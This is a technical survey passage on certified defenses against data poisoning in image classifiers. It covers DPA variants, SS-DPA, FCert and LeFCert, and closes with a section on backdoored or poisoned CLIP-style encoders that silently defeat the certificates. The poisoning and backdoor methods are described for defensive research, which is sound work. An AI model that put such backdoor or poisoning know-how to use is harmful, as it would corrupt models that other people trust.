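A defender can also improve the base classifiers without changing the augmentation or the features. Rezaei and colleagues did this in their boosted version of DPA, which averages 16 networks into one vote per partition to reduce training noise. If all 16 networks make the same mistake because their partition has too few relevant examples, averaging cannot correct it.

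Certified accuracy rose by 4.5 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack size, but training and prediction both take 16 times as much computation. The defender has to run 800 networks on every input with 50 partitions, and 19,200 networks with the 1,200 partitions used for MNIST.

Rezaei and colleagues' best-known result, an improvement of around 12% to 27% over the previous state of the art, comes from combining these stronger classifiers with their run-off rule, which holds a second vote between the two leading classes. The run-off alone improved the certified accuracy of ordinary DPA and Finite Aggregation by at most 3 to 4 percentage points. If the two effects add up, the stronger base classifiers account for at least two thirds of a 12-point gain and more than four fifths of a 27-point gain. This split is approximate because the run-off might help more or less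 with better base classifiers.

Finite Aggregation, the previous state of the art, also needs extra training. Wang and colleagues split the training set into smaller pieces than DPA would, then give copies of each piece to several base classifiers, so the classifiers' training sets overlap. If each piece goes to 16 classifiers and each classifier trains on as many images as in DPA, the ensemble has 16 times as many networks as DPA, the same number as the boosted version. The boosted version outperforms such an ensemble because averaging 16 networks trained on the same images makes each vote more reliable, whereas Finite Aggregation uses its extra networks to limit how many votes a poisoned image can change in the worst case.

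The gains from averaging and augmentation may overlap, so a defender who uses both may not get the full benefit of each. Both experiments started from Levine and Feizi's learner, and training longer on more varied images may remove some of the same noise that averaging removes.

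## Self-supervised features shared by all partitions

HOG features come from a fixed formula, so they can't adapt to the images in a particular dataset. A defender who trusts the training images but not their labels can learn better features from the images alone. Levine and Feizi's defense against label flipping, SS-DPA, does this. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 89%, compared with 44.5% for ordinary DPA.

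In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A base classifier in SS-DPA learns this way, since it can use all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images but perhaps only 50 labels. Self-supervised learning needs no human labels. It trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. The network becomes an encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector. The defender can then train a simple classifier on these vectors.

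### Two ways to learn features without labels

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) introduced RotNet, a method that rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a network to recognize the rotation. To recognize that a dog is upside down, the network has to locate the dog's head and legs and learn how dogs usually stand.

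Gidaris and colleagues trained the first two blocks of a Network-in-Network this way on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained only the last block with labels. This network reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained entirely with labels and 72.5% when the first two blocks had random weights. They then reduced the labeled images per class in steps from 5,000 to 20. With fewer than 1,000 per class, the RotNet features gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, and their advantage grew as the number of labels fell. Base classifiers are trained on similarly few labeled images, since splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 partitions leaves 100 per class in each, and 250 partitions leave 20.

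The second method is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The program makes two altered views of every image in a batch by cropping it, distorting its colors and, in the standard version, blurring it. The network learns to give the two views of one image similar outputs and views of different images dissimilar ones. For views i and j of the same image, the quantity to minimize is

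loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, m)/τ) ]

where s measures the similarity of two outputs, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every view m in the batch other than i. The loss is small when j resembles i much more than the other views do.

The color distortion is essential because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors. Without it, the network could match the crops by color alone and learn little about shapes. The best alterations for SimCLR also differ from the best ones for supervised learning. SimCLR features reached 61.1% accuracy on ImageNet with AutoAugment, which helped DPA's base classifiers, and 64.5% with SimCLR's own simpler alterations.

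### How SS-DPA works

The defender sorts the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assigns them to the k partitions in turn, so that the partitions differ in size by at most one image. The defender then trains one encoder on all the images without using their labels. Each base classifier learns from the encoder's features and the labels in its own partition, and the base classifiers vote as in DPA.

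The certified radius has the same formula as in DPA but counts flipped labels. Neither the sorted order nor the encoder depends on labels, so flipping a label changes only the training data of one base classifier and therefore at most one vote. As in DPA, training must be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the images and the random seed when they train the encoder. Their proof assumes that no image occurs twice with different labels. If one does, the defender can treat its copies as one image with a set of labels, and the radius then counts images whose label sets the attacker has changed.

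Many semi-supervised methods would take too much compute here. Temporal ensembling and interpolation consistency training, for example, train on labeled and unlabeled images together. Each of 1,000 base classifiers would have to process all 50,000 images, so training the ensemble would take 1,000 times as much compute as training one semi-supervised model. RotNet and SimCLR learn from the unlabeled images before using any labels, so the defender runs this step only once.

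Levine and Feizi used RotNet for MNIST and SimCLR for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They trained the SimCLR encoder for 1,000 passes over the images. Each base classifier on top of it was linear, computing a weighted sum of the features for each class. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, each base classifier took about 0.33 minutes to train, or about 5.5 hours for all of them on one GPU, excluding the encoder. Prediction also takes less computation than in DPA with the same k, because the encoder processes each new image once for all the linear classifiers.

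### Accuracy with few labels

The table shows the results, with the number of labels per classifier and the ceiling k/2 calculated from the settings.

| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Labels per classifier | Base-classifier accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness (label flips) | k/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1,500 |
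| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 500 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 50 | 50 |
| GTSRB | 200 | 196 | 91.5% | 96.3% | 99 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 200 |

With shared self-supervised features, increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with almost 26 points in ordinary DPA. A linear classifier trained on these features with 50 labels reached 75.8% accuracy, while a network trained from scratch on 1,000 labeled images reached only 56.4%. The shared features therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of more than 20, compared with about two for stronger augmentation.

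The median is at or just below the ceiling with 50 or 250 partitions on CIFAR-10 and with up to 200 on GTSRB, so better features could hardly raise it. With 50 partitions, a median of 25 means that for about half of the test images, at least 49 of the 50 base classifiers are right.

More than 1,000 partitions might give a still larger median on CIFAR-10. The median vote gap fell from 0.99 with 250 partitions to 0.78 with 1,000, or about 0.17% for each 1% less data per classifier. This is well below the 1% at which more partitions stop helping. But the gain must end at some point. With 5,000 partitions, each classifier would have ten labels and, on average, no examples of about a third of the classes.

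Voting corrects few errors when the base classifiers have plenty of labels. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was only 1.8 points more accurate than its average member, compared with about 14 points in ordinary DPA. All the classifiers use the same features, so most of them misclassify an image that the encoder places among images of another class. Clean accuracy of around 91% is probably close to the best a linear classifier can achieve with this encoder, however many labels it has.

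On MNIST, the gain over ordinary DPA was small. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and the median rose from 448 to 485 with 1,200 partitions and from 509 to 645 with 3,000. The features may have helped less because a network can already learn a fair amount about digits from a few examples. Rotation may also be a poor training task for digits, because a 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Levine and Feizi did not try SimCLR on MNIST or RotNet on the other datasets, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the dataset and how much to the encoder.

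### Leaving labels out instead of flipping them at random

The earlier defense of Rosenfeld and colleagues also uses features learned without labels, but it has no partitions. In principle, it trains many classifiers on copies of the whole training set in which each label has been flipped at random with probability q, and lets them vote. If the vote is very one-sided, a few more flips by an attacker cannot reverse it. For two classes, their basic bound on the number of flips is

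r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [ 2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q)) ]

where p is the winner's share of the vote. With q = 0.12, a share of 99% certifies only one flip, so certifying hundreds requires an almost unanimous vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues never have to train the many classifiers. They use least-squares linear classifiers, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, so they can bound p mathematically.

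On CIFAR-10, this defense certified half of the test images against 175 flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. Both used SimCLR features, so most of the difference probably comes from the voting method and the certificate. Without an attack, each base classifier in SS-DPA trains on a few unchanged labels, while random flipping trains each classifier on all the labels with no indication of which ones are wrong. Levine and Feizi found a similar difference in their earlier work on attacks that alter pixels in test images. On ImageNet, hiding most pixels certified the median image against 16 altered pixels, while changing pixels at random certified it against one.

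The comparison on MNIST is less fair to the older defense, because Rosenfeld and colleagues described each digit with only 30 features from independent component analysis, a simple linear method, while SS-DPA used a neural network. Their defense had a clean accuracy below 60% and could not certify most images against even 200 flips, while SS-DPA's median was 645. The difference reflects both the features and the certificate.

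### Why partitions of equal size help

DPA's hash function produces partitions of unequal size. If it spreads images at random and the average partition has 20, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so many partitions have fewer than 16 or more than 24. Sorting the images and assigning them by position makes the sizes equal. DPA can't do this because the attacker it defends against may insert images.

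Equal sizes help because learning curves are usually convex, with error falling steeply over the first few samples and then levelling off. Reducing a classifier's labels from 20 to 10 loses more accuracy than increasing them from 20 to 30 gains. By Jensen's inequality, the average error over unequal partitions is therefore higher than the error at the average size.

Levine and Feizi tested this by running SS-DPA with both kinds of partition. The table shows the four settings with the largest differences.

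| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Base-classifier accuracy, hashed | Base-classifier accuracy, sorted | Median, hashed | Median, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 78.6% | 80.8% | 460 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 606 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.4% | 75.8% | 387 | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.1% | 83.6% | 174 | 176 |

Sorting raised base-classifier accuracy in eight of nine settings and never lowered the median. In the five settings not shown, accuracy changed by at most 0.15 points and the median did not change.

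The gain from sorting depends on the number of labels and on how curved the learning curve is. MNIST with 1,200 partitions and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 both leave 50 labels per classifier, but sorting added 2.1 points on MNIST and only 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The SimCLR features made the CIFAR-10 curve fairly flat. Going from 50 to 200 labels added about 10 points on CIFAR-10, while going from 20 to 50 added 23 on MNIST.

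Sorting did not improve clean accuracy, which fell by at most 0.12 points in seven of the nine settings. Levine and Feizi suggest that base classifiers with equal partitions may be more accurate but make more similar errors.

### One label per classifier

Levine and Feizi used the maximum number of partitions on an easier task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. They split the 13,007 training images into 13,007 partitions, so each base classifier had a single label.

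They first divided the unlabeled images into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two average images. Each classifier has one labeled image. It votes for that image's label if the test image falls in the same cluster, and for the other digit if not. For example, a classifier whose labeled image is a 7 votes "7" for every test image in that cluster and "1" for every image in the other.

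The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and each of these predictions was certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set. On the same task, Rosenfeld and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 94.5%. They reported certified accuracy for up to 2,000 flips, and at 2,000 it was below 70%.

Every test image has the same certificate because the vote decides only which cluster contains the 1s. The radius of 5,952 implies that 12,456 training labels supported the right answer and 551, from images in the wrong cluster, supported the wrong one. If an attacker flips 5,952 of the supporting labels, the right answer still wins by 6,504 votes to 6,503. One more flip reverses the result and swaps the two digits in every prediction. The certificate is therefore exact here, whereas in most ensembles it is only a lower bound.

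This works because the clusters nearly match the classes before the learner sees any labels. The task is then almost the same as two-class bijection uncovering, the simplest task for which Wang and colleagues proved their conjecture, and one correct label is enough to solve it. The other 4.5% of test images are in the wrong cluster, so even a complete set of correct labels would not fix those errors.

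Harder tasks meet neither condition. Two average images can separate 1s from 7s, but photographs of cats and dogs differ in background, color and pose as much as in species, so clusters of raw pixels would not match the classes. More classes also make each label less informative. Suppose that CIFAR-10 had ten perfect clusters of 5,000 images. A classifier with one label could identify only one cluster and would abstain on images from the other nine. Each test image would then receive 5,000 votes, and an attacker could overturn them by flipping about 2,500 labels, or 5% of the training set, compared with almost 46% for the two digits.

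### One poisoned image can affect every vote

The SS-DPA certificate does not cover an attacker who inserts, deletes or alters images, because every image helps to train the encoder. A single inserted image can change the encoder's weights, and therefore the features that all k base classifiers use. The proof relies on a limit on how many votes one change can affect, but here one change can affect all k. The certified radius against general poisoning is therefore zero, even when the vote is unanimous.

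In SimCLR, every image in a batch enters the loss of all the others. Levine and Feizi trained their CIFAR-10 encoder in batches of 512, so if the program reshuffles the images on each pass, any two images share a batch about ten times in 1,000 passes. An inserted image also changes the sorted order and therefore the partitions. Assigning images to partitions by a hash would keep the other images in their partitions, but the inserted image would still affect the encoder.

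Inserting one image may well have no practical effect, since a changed encoder need not change any predictions, but attacks on unlabeled data do exist. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack on methods that guess labels for unlabeled examples and then train on the guesses. It requires control of only 0.1% of the unlabeled data. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) considers attackers who add up to 0.5% of an encoder's training images so that classifiers built on the encoder assign certain inputs to a class the attacker has chosen. After reviewing such attacks, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) concludes that training on unlabeled data is not inherently safe. None of this work tested SS-DPA, but it shows that the assumption of clean images matters in practice.

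Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on where the data come from. A company that takes its own photographs and pays outside workers to label them can trust the images more than the labels. But if a spam filter learns from its users' reports, spammers can send messages as well as mislabel them. Images collected from the open web carry the same risk.

The CIFAR-10 medians, 392 for SS-DPA and 9 for DPA, therefore measure protection against different attacks. The table compares the median number of changes that each defense certifies, using the k with the largest median.

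| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DPA, 50 partitions | SS-DPA, 1,000 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting or deleting images | 9 | no guarantee |
| Altering images | 4 | no guarantee |
| Flipping labels | 9 | 392 |

DPA's hash uses only the pixels, so a relabeled image stays in its partition and can change only one vote. DPA therefore certifies nine flipped labels, rather than the four that would result from counting each flip as a deletion and an insertion. The last row thus compares the two defenses against the same attack. In that row, the shared features and the larger k they allow increase the median more than fortyfold.

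A defender could restore the general guarantee by training a separate encoder on each partition's images, but would lose most of the benefit. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 1,800 dog and fish photographs were too few for deep unsupervised feature learning, and splitting CIFAR-10 into as few as 50 partitions leaves only 1,000 images in each. The defender could instead use an encoder trained on outside data, but the guarantee would then require that the attacker cannot poison that data.

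### Later semi-supervised ensembles

Gosch and colleagues generalize SS-DPA's use of trusted data. They divide a dataset into objects known to be clean and objects that an attacker may change. Every base classifier may use all the clean objects, but the defender must partition the others.

They applied this to the citation network Cora-ML, where 843 of the 2,810 papers are labeled for training with one of seven subjects. To certify against flipped labels, they assumed the papers' features and citations were clean. With 80 partitions, each base classifier had about ten labels to train on, and an ordinary ensemble was only about 40% accurate.

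Each classifier therefore adds pseudo-labels, which are guesses that it treats as labels in further training. It first spreads its few labels along the citations by repeating the step

S ← α · A · S + (1 − α) · Y

where S holds each paper's score for each subject, A describes the citations, Y holds the known labels, and α is 0.9. It adds the 50 highest-scoring papers per subject to its training set. It then trains a neural network on the larger set, adds that network's most confident predictions in the same way, and trains again. The ensemble's clean accuracy rose to about 80%, similar to the 78.8% of a single network trained on all the labels.

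A flipped label can produce many wrong pseudo-labels, but only within its own partition, so it still changes at most one vote. Adding ten or fewer pseudo-labels per subject gave the classifiers too little to learn from, while adding 600 or more included too many wrong ones. Spreading labels before training a network generally worked better than training the network first, probably because a network learns little from ten labels.

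Unlike SS-DPA, this method uses the whole citation network again for every partition, so it needs more computation as k grows. Spreading labels is fast enough to make this practical, and Gosch and colleagues also ran the label-flipping version on a network of 169,343 papers. The method depends on linked papers usually having the same subject. On Cora-ML, using more than about 100 partitions would leave some classifiers with no labels.

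For images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues reuse Levine and Feizi's encoders, again assuming clean images, and derive tighter certificates from the same features. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes a way to relax that assumption. Each classifier sees only its own subset of the input features, such as certain pixels, for every training image, and only its own share of the labels. An attacker who changes one input feature then affects only one classifier, even if they change it in many images. The paper leaves open whether this certifies more than its version without semi-supervised learning, since the answer depends on the application and learning method.

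## Few-shot classifiers on encoders pretrained on outside data

A defender can avoid SS-DPA's weakness to inserted and altered images by using an encoder that someone else trained earlier on other data. Because this encoder is fixed before the attack, like the HOG formula, a poisoned training image can change only its own feature vector. The DPA certificate therefore covers arbitrary changes to the task's training set again, provided the defender can trust the encoder's supplier.

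Most of the experiments use one of two encoders, CLIP or DINOv2. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), combines an image encoder and a text encoder. The two were trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet so that an image's features resemble those of its own caption and not those of other captions. Meta's DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) learns from images alone. Its "student" network was trained on 142 million images to match the output of a "teacher" network, which sees a different crop of the same image and whose weights are a running average of the student's.

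### Classifying from a handful of images

Few-shot classification means learning to classify from only a few labeled images per class, which may be enough when the features are good. A 5-way 5-shot task has five classes and five labeled images of each.

The simplest few-shot learner averages the feature vectors of each class into a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. One poisoned image with an unusual feature vector can move the average far. Another common learner, the linear probe, trains a linear classifier on the features. Shafahi and colleagues fooled this kind of classifier with a single altered dog picture.

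CLIP can also classify without any labeled images, which is called zero-shot classification. The defender writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the class whose text features are most similar to the features of the new image. Because this uses no training images from the task, poisoning them has no effect, and every prediction is certified against such attacks of any size.

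The predictions can still be wrong, because they depend on how well the texts separate the classes. In one of OpenAI's tests, CLIP chose the right description for 91.8% of surveillance images. When the options also included a description that was close but wrong, such as a parking lot with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%.

### Five images per partition

A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 training images. Splitting them into five partitions leaves an average of five in each, and even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to at most two changes.

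Many partitions will also lack at least one class. If a hash assigns the images at random, each partition has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no image of a given class, and only about 14% of partitions contain all five classes. A base classifier trained without dog images cannot vote "dog", so on average only 3.4 of the five base classifiers can vote for the correct class. Using fewer partitions makes missing classes rarer, but with three partitions the certified radius is at most 1.

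A defender who decides how many images to collect for each class can do better by putting exactly one image of each class in every partition. No partition is then missing a class, but each base classifier still has only one example per class to learn from.

### FCert: ignoring the most extreme distances

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) is a certified defense for few-shot tasks that does not partition the training data. It measures the distance between the test image's features and those of every training image. For each class, it drops the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

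Let K be the number of training images per class, d(1) to d(K) one class's distances in increasing order, and t the number dropped at each end. The class's robust distance is

R = [ d(t+1) + … + d(K−t) ] / (K − 2t)

An attacker who alters r of the K images can change r of the distances. If r is at most t, the highest and lowest values that R can then reach are

R_high(r) = [ d(t+1+r) + … + d(K−t+r) ] / (K − 2t)

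R_low(r) = [ d(t+1−r) + … + d(K−t−r) ] / (K − 2t)

To raise R as far as possible, the attacker replaces the r smallest distances with values at least as large as the current largest. The remaining distances each move down r places in the order, so the average covers distances that were r places higher. This attack is optimal because replacing a larger distance instead of a smaller one cannot give a higher average, and raising the replaced distances further has no effect, since FCert drops them. The same argument in reverse gives the lowest value of R.

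In the paper's example, a class has five images at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and FCert drops the smallest and largest distances. The robust distance R is the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3. An attacker who can alter one image and wants this class to lose raises R the most by changing the distance of 1 to 5 or more. FCert then averages 3, 4 and 5, so R rises to 4. An attacker who wants this class to win lowers R the most by changing the distance of 5 to 1 or less, which reduces R to 2.

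The prediction is safe if the winning class's highest possible value is below every rival's lowest possible value. Wang, Zou and Jia consider two threat models. In a group attack, the attacker may alter r images in total. The attacker does best by dividing them between the winning class and one rival, so FCert checks every such division. In an individual attack, the attacker may alter r images in every class. When r is 2, that allows changes to up to 10 of the 25 images.

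Suppose "cat" has the distances above, "dog" has distances 5 to 9, and FCert drops two at each end. Only the median remains, which is 3 for "cat" and 7 for "dog". If the attacker alters two images in total, the medians can become 5 and 7, 4 and 6, or 3 and 5, depending on how the two images are split between the classes. FCert still predicts "cat" in each case, so the certified size is 2 for group attacks. If the attacker alters two images in each class, the medians can tie at 5, so the certified size for individual attacks is only 1.

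The certified size cannot exceed t, which must be less than half of K. A better proof could not remove this limit. An attacker who controls three of the five dog images can replace them with copies of the test image, which reduces the median distance for "dog" to zero.

Wang, Zou and Jia also prove that the certificate is tight. If the attacker can alter one more image than the certified size, some attack changes the prediction or produces a tie. The attacker can raise the winning class's distance by replacing some of that class's images with copies of the farthest one. The labels stay correct, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

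Both threat models fix the number of images per class and count an altered image as one change, whereas the general poisoning model counts it as two. Attacks on such small training sets may also be uncommon. The reviewers of the FCert paper questioned how realistic these attacks are, and Wang, Zou and Jia acknowledge that an attacker may have no access to a few images from a trusted source.

### How FCert compares with voting

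Wang, Zou and Jia tested FCert on CUB200-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species), CIFAR-FS (small photographs from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100) and tieredImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with 608 classes). They used CLIP and DINOv2 features and tasks with 5, 10 or 15 classes and the same number of images per class. For each setting they drew 20 random tasks with one test image per class, so each 5-class setting has 100 test images.

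DPA used K partitions, so each held an average of one image per class. Bagging used 1,000 random subsamples, which also averaged one image per class. Both methods used prototype classifiers as their base classifiers. The third baseline was a vote among the K nearest neighbors.

Without poisoning, FCert was about as accurate as ordinary prototypes and linear probes. Under attack, it had higher certified accuracy than all three certified baselines. Its certified accuracy was even higher than the accuracy that prototypes and linear probes kept under one attack, similar to the one used by Shafahi and colleagues. FCert was as fast as ordinary prototypes, taking about 8 milliseconds per test image with CLIP, compared with nearly 300 milliseconds for bagging.

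Group attacks are a fairer comparison than individual attacks, which put DPA at a severe disadvantage. An attacker who alters one image in each of five classes can corrupt all five partitions, but DPA's ordinary certificate holds only if at most half of them are corrupted.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures for group attacks on 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP features, but does not test bagging. The table shows certified accuracy by the total number of altered images.

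| Dataset | Method | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Nearest neighbors | 80% | 76% | 48% |
| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| tieredImageNet | Nearest neighbors | 82% | 76% | 56% |
| tieredImageNet | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| CUB200-2011 | Nearest neighbors | 86% | 78% | 46% |
| CUB200-2011 | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% |
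| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% |

None of the three methods certified anything against five altered images. FCert's lead over DPA is much less consistent here than in the original paper. DPA certified more than FCert against one altered image on two of the three datasets, and the two methods certified the same share against three altered images on CUB200-2011. Each figure comes from 50 test images, so one image accounts for 2 percentage points. Only the 12-point lead on CIFAR-FS is large enough to suggest a real difference.

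The comparison also depends on how DPA assigns images to partitions. Lai and colleagues assume that an altered image changes one vote, which is true if the image stays in its partition. With Levine and Feizi's pixel hash, the image could move to another partition and change two votes, so DPA with ten partitions could certify robustness to at most two altered images.

Attacks larger than the certified size can sharply reduce FCert's accuracy in practice. Wang, Zou and Jia attacked FCert on bird tasks with 15 classes and 15 images per class. FCert was set to drop the five smallest and five largest distances. Accuracy was 98.0% without poisoning and 94.0% with four images altered in every class. It fell to 53.6% with six altered per class, one more than FCert can certify, and to zero with eight.

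### Why distances can certify more than votes

Voting discards some of the information in the distances. Suppose that cat images lie at distances 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 from a test image, and dog images at 1, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Except for the cat at 9 and the dog at 1, the cats are all closer than the dogs. Suppose also that DPA puts one cat and one dog in each partition, and each partition votes for the class of its closer image. If the cat at 9 shares a partition with the dog at 6, and the cat at 2 shares one with the dog at 1, "dog" gets two votes. "Cat" then wins by only 3 to 2, a margin too small to certify the prediction against any poisoning.

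FCert compares the cat median of 4 with the dog median of 7. Altering one image can raise the cat median to 5 or lower the dog median to 6. FCert still predicts "cat" in either case, so it certifies the prediction against one change. The unusual images have no effect because FCert drops them, whereas in DPA the correct class loses a vote for each one.

DPA can also certify more changes than FCert. Suppose the cats are at distances 1 to 5 and the dogs at distances 2 to 6, and each cat shares a partition with the next-farthest dog. DPA then gets a unanimous vote and certifies two changes, while FCert certifies none because altering a single image can make the two medians equal. Such pairings are rare when images are assigned at random, but examples like these show why neither method has to certify more changes on every test image.

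FCert can do better than DPA even if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, because the conjecture makes DPA optimal only up to a constant factor. With N images in C classes, FCert can certify against at most about N/(2C) altered images, since it needs a majority of clean images in each class. DPA has about the same limit when each partition contains one image per class. Both limits are proportional to N/C, as the conjecture predicts for a task with perfect features, but the methods differ in how often they reach the limit. With only 25 or 50 images, this difference determines whether a prediction is certified against one altered image or three.

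### Adding the names of the classes

FCert uses only CLIP's image encoder. Lai and colleagues' method, LeFCert, also uses the text features of the class names, which an attacker cannot change by poisoning the training images. For each class, it calculates the score

R = Σ p + λ · q̄ · d(x, text)

and predicts the class with the lowest score. Here Σ p is the sum of the distances between the test image and the class's training images, q̄ is the average distance between those training images and the class name, and d(x, text) is the distance between the test image and the class name. LeFCert drops the extreme values from both sets of distances before calculating Σ p and q̄. The constant λ sets the weight of the text, and with λ = 0 the method is the same as FCert.

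Lai and colleagues wanted the text to count more for classes whose images match their names well. Their first version of the score, which uses similarities, does this. The later version uses distances instead and gives the text more weight when the match is poor. The certificate is still valid because its bounds apply to the score as defined.

The bounds come from FCert's argument, applied separately to each set of distances. They may be somewhat pessimistic, because the images an attacker would alter to change Σ p may not be the best ones for changing q̄.

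On the 50 test images per dataset described above, LeFCert certified 96% against three altered images on CIFAR-FS, 92% on tieredImageNet and 84% on CUB200-2011. FCert certified 72%, 70% and 66%. Clean accuracy was 98%, 98% and 96%.

Lai and colleagues also ran a larger test with 100 test images from each of five classes, but they used the same 50 training images for all of them. The last row for each dataset shows a collective certificate for the whole test set, like the one Chen and colleagues computed for bagging.

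| Dataset | Method | 0 altered | 2 altered | 3 altered | 4 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 85% | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert, collective | 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 88% | 76% | 64% | 49% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 99% | 93% | 85% | 71% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert, collective | 99% | 95% | 91% | 85% |

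The class names clearly help, but it is unclear how much the training images still contribute. Lai and colleagues set λ to 25, so the text may dominate the score. They describe zero-shot classification as limited in accuracy but did not include it in the comparison. It would have been an important baseline because its certified accuracy is the same at every attack size, whereas LeFCert's falls to zero at five altered images. If CLIP with class names alone is nearly as accurate as LeFCert on these tasks, a defender worried about poisoning would be better off using it.

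The approach also works outside image recognition. On the citation network CiteSeer, with an encoder trained on graphs and text, LeFCert certified 49% of test papers against three altered papers, compared with 19% for FCert and 16% for DPA. FCert's clean accuracy there was 53%, below DPA's 65%, so dropping the extreme distances can reduce accuracy when the features are weaker.

Another variant certifies more altered images by assuming the attacker changes each one only slightly. It averages the features of 1,000 noisy copies of every image, which limits how far a small change can move the averaged features, and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. On tieredImageNet, it certified 48% of test images against seven altered images. It took about an hour for 50 test images, compared with 5.5 seconds for ordinary LeFCert. The certificate also covers only tiny changes. If pixel values run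 from 0 to 1, an attacker could change only about 650 of an image's 150,000 values by one brightness level.

### Pretrained features on larger datasets

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published certified accuracy for DPA with frozen CLIP or DINOv2 features on the full CIFAR-10 or ImageNet training set. The closest results come from related voting methods.

Jia and colleagues tested bagging on CIFAR-10 with features from Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet. Each base classifier trained on 100 images, and certified accuracy was much higher than without pretraining. In a later version of their nearest-neighbor paper, they used CLIP as the pretrained network, and the gain over HOG features at 500 poisoned images was 43.0 percentage points instead of 40.6.

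With 1,000 hashed partitions on CIFAR-10, SS-DPA certified a median of 387 label flips, which gives a rough estimate of what DPA could certify with an encoder pretrained on outside data. If that encoder's features were as good as SS-DPA's, the votes would be about the same, and DPA's certificate would cover a median of 387 insertions or deletions, or 193 altered images. Levine and Feizi's best median for networks trained from scratch was 9. The estimate could be too high or too low because SS-DPA's encoder learned from CIFAR-10's own images, while CLIP and DINOv2 learned from far more images of other kinds.

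### When the pretraining data contain poison

All of these guarantees depend on the encoder. If an attacker has poisoned it, the defender can still calculate a certificate, but the certified answer may be wrong. For example, a backdoored encoder might give every image with a certain trigger the features of a typical cat. The features of a dog photograph with the trigger would then be close to those of all the cat images in the training set. DPA, nearest neighbors and FCert would all classify the photograph as a cat and certify that answer with a large radius.

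According to Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, such attacks succeed almost every time with only 0.01% of CLIP's training data poisoned. That is about 300 pairs in a dataset of three million, or 40,000 in one as large as OpenAI's. They also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, and in a popular model released by the open-source project OpenCLIP. A defender can therefore download a backdoored encoder even if nobody planned an attack. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) also presents poisoning and backdoor attacks on CLIP that work through the captions.

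Wang, Zou and Jia assume that the encoder comes from a trusted company. They argue that known targeted attacks on pretraining change the features of only a few chosen inputs, and that a known attack on overall accuracy would have to poison the entire pretraining set. This argument is reasonable for average accuracy over many test images, but less reassuring for someone who needs one particular prediction to be safe, since the attacker may have chosen that input. The argument also does not address backdoors, which can affect any input that carries the trigger.

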